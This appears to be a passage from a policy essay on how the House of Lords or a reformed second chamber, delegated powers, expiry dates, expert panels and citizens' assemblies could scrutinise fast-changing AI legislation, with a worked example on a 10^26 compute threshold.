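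How far a mandate changes behaviour is partly an empirical question, and the European Parliament provides a good test. National parliaments chose its members until June 1979, when voters first elected them directly. That December the new members rejected the European Community's budget, which their predecessors had the power to do but never did. The Parliament had also doubled in size, and its members no longer had to sit in a national parliament as well, so direct election may not fully explain the rejection.

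Believing in its own legitimacy may be enough to make an unelected body challenge ministers. After 1999 most peers said they had grown more confident about doing so, though the new party balance also gave them more chances. Labour won the 2005 election with 35% of the vote. Liberal Democrat peers, though unelected themselves, used that result to justify disputing whether the Salisbury convention still bound them and resisting the government's manifesto plan for identity cards.

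In Canada, selection on merit seems to have made senators more willing to propose changes, but they still almost never insisted on one after MPs rejected it. The elected Australian senators who gave Howard's government a majority had a mandate but made little use of it. Members will probably keep resisting a government only if they believe they are entitled to and have some independence from it.

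A new chamber therefore may not show the Lords' restraint. In 2006, a parliamentary committee on the conventions between the two houses warned that an electoral mandate would call the Lords' role as a revising chamber into question. If Burnham's senators inherited the Lords' present powers, they might well use them more often, and would have little reason to follow a convention that unelected peers accepted in 1945. They could then block a government's manifesto bill on AI for a year, whereas today the government expects only amendments.

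## Can slow review keep pace with AI, and what design would help?

A year's delay could matter more for an AI law than for most others, because developers may have replaced the models its drafters had in mind by the time the law takes effect. But if Parliament acts at once, it may regulate a technology before anyone knows much about what it does.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that control is by then "costly and slow". Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate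 Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

Britain's Online Safety Act ran into this problem within three years. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Act covers chatbots that work as search engines, produce pornography or operate within social media. The Act generally does not cover other images and videos that a chatbot makes without searching the internet. Ofcom acknowledged that it therefore lacked the power to act against Grok over sexualised images that users had made with the chatbot.

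The dilemma does not always hold, however. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge relied mainly on the experience of nuclear power, pollution and cars up to the 1970s, and regulators have often caught up since. For example, estimated annual deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators did best where they already understood how a technology caused harm, or where a few competent organisations ran all the risky facilities. They did worst with new kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people react, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

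General-purpose AI seems to belong in the difficult group. Training the largest models looks a little like nuclear power, since few companies can afford it, but millions of people use the resulting models, and anyone can download some of them. A law could therefore regulate training in time and still lag behind use. Catching up also works only if the damage done in the meantime can be reversed.

Collingridge's remedy was to make mistakes easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his suggestions, including keeping options open, preventing a technology from becoming entrenched, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. His concern about dogmatism applies to review bodies too, since a committee that has defended a definition for three years may be reluctant to admit that it no longer works. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly presents Collingridge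 as favouring rules that adapt to new evidence, and describes this as especially relevant to AI.

### How good must a review be to justify the wait?

Suppose a law would bring 10 units of benefit a month, and reviewing it would take six months. If the law stays useful for 60 months from today, passing it now yields 600 units. A reviewed version would have only 54 months left, so the review would have to raise the monthly benefit by about 11%, to about 11.1 units, to match that total.

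If the law stays useful for only 18 months, passing it now yields 180 units. The reviewed version would be useful for only 12 of those months, so it would need to yield 15 units a month to match that, an improvement of 50%. In general, the improvement needed is the length of the review divided by the useful time left after it. A two-month review of the 18-month law would need to improve it by only 12.5%, so a quick review that catches the worst flaws may be better than a thorough one.

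These results change a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Net cost of a six-month review | Improvement needed if useful for 60 months | Improvement needed if useful for 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | 60 units | 11% | 50% |
| An existing rule already provides 7 of the 10 units | 18 units | 3% | 15% |
| The review prevents some lasting harm | 10 units | 2% | 8% |
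| The law is worth twice as much in the first six months | 120 units | 22% | 100% |

Delay does less harm when a rule already exists, because the public loses only the extra 3 units a month that the new law would add. This might apply to an AI bill that mostly restates data protection law.

The lasting harm in the table comes from a flaw whose damage repeal would not undo. For instance, a law might make companies keep records that criminals then steal. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of such a flaw, the damage would be 500 units, and a review would catch the flaw half the time. The review then prevents 50 units of harm on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 500), nearly as much as the 60 lost through delay.

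Waiting can do lasting harm as well. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that market dominance and dependence on particular infrastructure can be hard or impossible to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. If companies are about to adopt designs that will be hard to change, the law may be worth 20 units a month for the next six months and 10 a month after that. A review would then have to double the value of the 18-month law.

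Nobody can measure these units, and the calculation assumes that a law takes effect on the day it passes, though many take effect later. Ministers expect to spend more than three years on detailed rules under the Automated Vehicles Act, and a review that ran alongside that work would have added no delay. The law commissions' review before the Act took 46 months but probably did little harm, because Britain had hardly any self-driving cars to regulate.

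Parliament could also pass a law now and review it while it is in force, which keeps the benefits of acting early. But companies may then have to adapt twice, and Parliament may never carry out the review.

Different parts of one bill also go out of date at different speeds. A rule about which company is responsible for harm might last for decades, while a computing power threshold might be obsolete in 18 months. It makes sense to spend more time on the rule and keep the threshold easy to change.

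### Rules that ministers can change

Governments usually use delegated powers to update the parts of a law that date quickly. Two British Acts of April 2026 created such powers over AI and online services. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers expand the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious crimes. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act gave them the power over children's access to online services that Lord Nash had pushed to make a duty.

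Both houses must approve regulations under these powers, but neither can amend them. If ministers chose the wrong age or left out a dangerous service, peers could only accept or reject the regulations as a whole. Baroness Smith of Basildon, then Labour's leader in the Lords, complained to the Select Committee on the Constitution in 2018 about having only "the nuclear option of a veto or nothing". Peers have rejected regulations only a handful of times since 1950, and MPs last did so in 1979. Parliament therefore cannot amend the rules most likely to need frequent revision, although amendment is what a revising chamber does best.

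England and Fox (2026), in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, examined the powers as ministers first proposed them. Ministers said they wanted to apply existing duties to chatbot providers. But because the text only listed this as something the power "includes", they could also have created new crimes, charged fees or given themselves further powers. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, noted that they could have made it an offence to possess certain AI tools.

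The case for such powers is that harms can spread faster than Parliament can pass Acts. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, quotes the criminologist Elena Martellozzo, who said that online threats were emerging at "extraordinary speed" and that the powers were tied to specific harms. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, criticised the AI power for leaving out chatbots that encourage addiction or harm mental health, because ministers had attached it to a crime bill and it therefore had to concern illegal activity. In Open Rights Group's *Online harms*, the campaigner James Baker called the government's approach "whack-a-mole".

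Ministers also said that regulations would let them act on their consultation about children "within months, not years". England and Fox thought this contrast overstated, because Parliament can pass a short bill within weeks or even days if it has to. The timetable so far supports them:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 29 April 2026 | The Act becomes law |
| 26 May 2026 | The consultation closes |
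| 15 June 2026 | The government announces its plans |
| 8 December 2026 | Ministers lay draft regulations before Parliament |
| 26 May 2027 | Restrictions begin, if both houses approve |

Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom* (2026) reports the June announcement, and EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026) gives the later dates. The restrictions would start almost 13 months after the Act passed. Ministers and officials spent nearly six of those months turning the announcement into a draft, which they would also have needed to do for a bill. Using regulations may have saved some time, but probably much less than the slogan implied. Regulations are also easier to challenge, because British courts can strike them down but can't strike down Acts.

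Parliament can make a delegated power safer by setting limits on it. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers change the age at which children can consent to an online service using their data, but only to an age between 13 and 16, a range that members debated. The Act's main power over children's access to services sets no minimum or maximum age below adulthood. It also allows regulations to refer to technical standards "as published from time to time", so a standards body could change what companies must do without a new vote. This keeps rules current quickly, but it moves the decision even further from elected members.

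### The Lords committees and the missing AI question

The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines almost every bill when it reaches the Lords. According to the Hansard Society, the committee works from a memorandum in which the department lists each delegated power, the reason for it and the scrutiny it would receive. It then reports on whether any power is inappropriate or needs more scrutiny. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines regulations after ministers lay them and tells the House which ones deserve attention.

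These committees can only advise, but ministers often act on their advice. In February 2026 the government changed several delegated powers in the Crime and Policing Bill, mainly to meet recommendations from the Delegated Powers Committee and the Constitution Committee, the minister Lord Katz told peers (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament). But the AI power was introduced at report stage in the Lords, after MPs had finished all their main stages, so the committees had much less time to examine it than they would have had for a power in the original bill.

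Poor information is another problem. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a Crossbencher's complaint in March that regulations very often came without any impact assessment or useful explanation, and that several under the Online Safety Act had been unimpressive in this respect. The committees also lack the staff to test an AI model. They are good at noticing that a minister could change a threshold to any number, but would need outside help to judge which number is right.

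In October the Lords had no plans for a regular question on AI, according to an answer published by UK Parliament, because peers can already ask topical and urgent questions. A regular question would have helped only a little, since it would give peers a few minutes with a minister and no way to change a rule. A fixed date for examining the rules, with specialist evidence, would be more useful.

England and Fox propose a larger reform, in which a parliamentary committee would sort regulations by importance and a new Commons committee would take evidence on the major ones. MPs still could not rewrite the regulations, but they could amend the approval motion to make approval conditional on specified changes. This largely avoids Smith's 2018 objection that amending regulations would make them too much like Acts. The reform would improve scrutiny mainly by strengthening the Commons, without giving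 appointed members more power, but a government with a loyal majority could still get its way.

### Five designs

Some designs would put the expert work before a bill, some during its passage and some after it becomes law:

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Democratic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-legislative panel | Adds months before the bill, but may save time later | Good, if specialists give evidence | Strong, since both houses can still amend everything |
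| Short suspensory veto | Delay has a fixed maximum | No better than the chamber's members and staff | The elected house decides in the end |
| Duty to comply or explain | Can take only weeks | As good as the advisory body | Ministers decide, but must give public reasons |
| Expiry date with scheduled expert review | No delay at the start, but repeated work later | Good, and can use recent evidence | Strong if renewal needs a vote |
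| Expert body with a citizens' assembly | Slow, often several months or more | Specialists on facts, public on values | Members chosen by lot advise elected ones |

A joint committee of MPs and peers took about five months in 2021 to review the draft Online Safety Bill before it was introduced. IET's *Parliamentarians call for major changes to Online Safety Bill* lists recommendations including covering scam advertisements, requiring all pornography sites to keep children out, and dealing with people who send flashing images to users with epilepsy. The final Act did all three. But the committee reported almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act left the gap that Grok exposed. Early review can improve a bill's treatment of known harms, but members can't use it to learn about products that don't exist yet.

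A panel can also work alongside a bill. In 2016 the Lords sent two disputed clauses of the Trade Union Bill to a select committee while the bill carried on. Smith, who proposed this, recalled that a Conservative member with firm views on the bill admitted, "I didn't realise how little I knew about trade unions." The final Act applied its main new rule on political funds only to new union members, as the committee had suggested. A parallel committee on an AI bill could hear from model testers without adding to the delay.

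A suspensory veto suits AI legislation only if it is short. By the earlier formula, a one-year delay to a law that stays useful for 18 months would have to improve the law by 200% to make up for the lost time. A power to delay for that long is close to a power to block. The Irish constitution gives the upper house, the Seanad, 90 days to consider most bills. If it rejects a bill or fails to finish, the lower house can then declare the bill passed. A three-month delay would require an improvement of only 20%, and opponents could not defeat a bill by prolonging debate until time ran out, as they did with the assisted dying bill at Westminster.

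A duty to comply or explain is quicker still, but ministers can meet it while rejecting most of the advice, as the example of Britain's climate committee shows. The 2026 Children's Act has a weak version. Ofcom must publish the advice that ministers request from it, and ministers must explain any missed deadline for regulations, but they do not have to explain why they departed from the advice. The quality of reasons matters too. Smith said that when the Commons rejected Lords amendments, its reasons often amounted to "We don't like it". A better duty would require ministers to answer each recommendation and publish the evidence before members vote.

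### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Britain has put an expiry date on a rushed technology law before. In July 2014 Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in four days, letting the government make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The Act was set to expire at the end of 2016, and it required the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, then David Anderson, to examine the subject before then. He reported in June 2015. The government published a draft replacement that November, and parliamentary committees examined it before it became the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016.

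The deadline forced ministers to return to Parliament, and Anderson's report gave members a much better starting point than they had in 2014. But the deadline did not protect people in the meantime. In July 2015, a year after the temporary Act took effect, the High Court found that part of it breached EU law. Expiry dates work better for rules whose mistakes are easy to undo than for rules that put people's private records at risk.

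Laws without an expiry date tend to be reviewed late. British departments are supposed to assess most new Acts three to five years after they pass, by which time an 18-month AI rule would be long out of date. The reviewer's independence also matters. The Home Office evaluated its own ban on legal highs, whereas Anderson was independent of the department whose powers he examined.

Some AI laws already include scheduled reviews. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update that definition. The department can't change the number itself, so elected legislators keep control, but they may ignore its advice.

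The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more freedom to change the computing threshold. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if they extend the deadline, but cannot amend it. The Commission's power lasts for five years and then renews automatically unless one of them objects. Automatic renewal saves time, but it means that those who want to end the power have to act.

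*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as the default for emerging technologies, including AI. It warns that companies may find ways round a rule, and that a review held before the rule takes effect cannot observe this. For extreme risks, it recommends working through scenarios in advance, because a government cannot wait for a catastrophe and then learn from it.

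Expiry also has drawbacks. Companies may put off complying with a rule they expect to lapse, and lobbyists get another chance to weaken it at each renewal. A legislature with dozens of expiring rules might renew them all without reading the reviews.

The effect of a time limit depends on what expires. Nash's failed two-year limit would have ended ministers' power to amend Acts through new regulations, but regulations they had already made would have stayed in force. This design would protect Parliament's authority without leaving children or companies suddenly unsure of the law, though it would not update a rule that had stopped working.

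### Experts and citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland used one before it changed its abortion law. Ninety-nine members of the public met over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017, with lawyers and doctors advising on the evidence. A parliamentary committee then examined their proposals, and voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum in May 2018. The assembly's work helped politicians deal with a subject they had avoided for years.

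Belgium tried the method on AI during its presidency of the EU Council in 2024. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and gave their views on how Europe should use and control the technology. They had no bill to review, so their recommendations were mostly general principles.

Expertise gives nobody authority over other people's values, and an assembly could help with this problem. Specialists could estimate how often a safety test would miss a dangerous model, and the assembly could consider how much risk is acceptable and what people should give up to reduce it. Voters can't remove its members either, but everyone has a roughly equal chance of being picked, and members return to ordinary life afterwards. Whoever selects the experts can still influence the result, so both sides of a dispute should have a say in that choice.

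An assembly that meets for six months would be too slow to set a threshold that needs changing every year or so. It is better suited to lasting questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, and a legislature could rely on its answer through several rounds of technical revision.

### One clause under two designs

Suppose a British bill defined a frontier model as any AI model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Suppose also that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every year. A developer could then match the capability of a 10^26 model with about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations after 18 months, and about 1.3 × 10^25 after three years. The bill's definition would not cover these later models.

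Under the usual British design, peers examine the clause before it becomes law, and ministers get the power to change its threshold. Peers might notice that the clause does not mention fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, so a company could stop just short of the threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. They might also ask how the clause treats a small model trained on a larger model's answers. Amendments on these points could stay useful for years.

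The threshold would be harder for peers to control. Suppose that after 18 months ministers propose lowering it from 10^26 to 8 × 10^25, while peers think it should be 3.5 × 10^25. Peers can't substitute their own figure, and rejecting the regulations would leave the threshold at 10^26, even further from what they want, so they would probably approve. If ministers proposed nothing, peers would have no regulations to vote on, and the law would cover less of the technology each year.

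Now suppose the number expires after 18 months. After 12 months, an expert panel reports which models the clause covered and which equally capable ones it missed, and recommends a figure of 3.5 × 10^25. Ministers have two months to accept that figure or publish their reasons for choosing another. Both houses then vote, and MPs can attach conditions. This design makes it harder for ministers to do nothing, and it lets members compare the government's number with an independent one.

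This design would handle the fine-tuning loophole less well if Parliament had rushed the original clause, because companies could exploit the loophole until the first review. It also needs a rule for when the houses cannot agree in time. If the definition lapsed, opponents of regulation would only have to stall. Parliament could instead write into the Act that the threshold is halved until members vote for a new one. That would lower it from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, which is still too high but much closer to the right level, and elected members would have chosen the fallback themselves.

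A bill could use both designs, with peers examining the wording before it passes and the panel reviewing the number afterwards. The panel should also be free to recommend dropping computing power as the measure. If the danger comes to depend mainly on the tools and permissions that companies give their agents, changing the number will not fix the clause.
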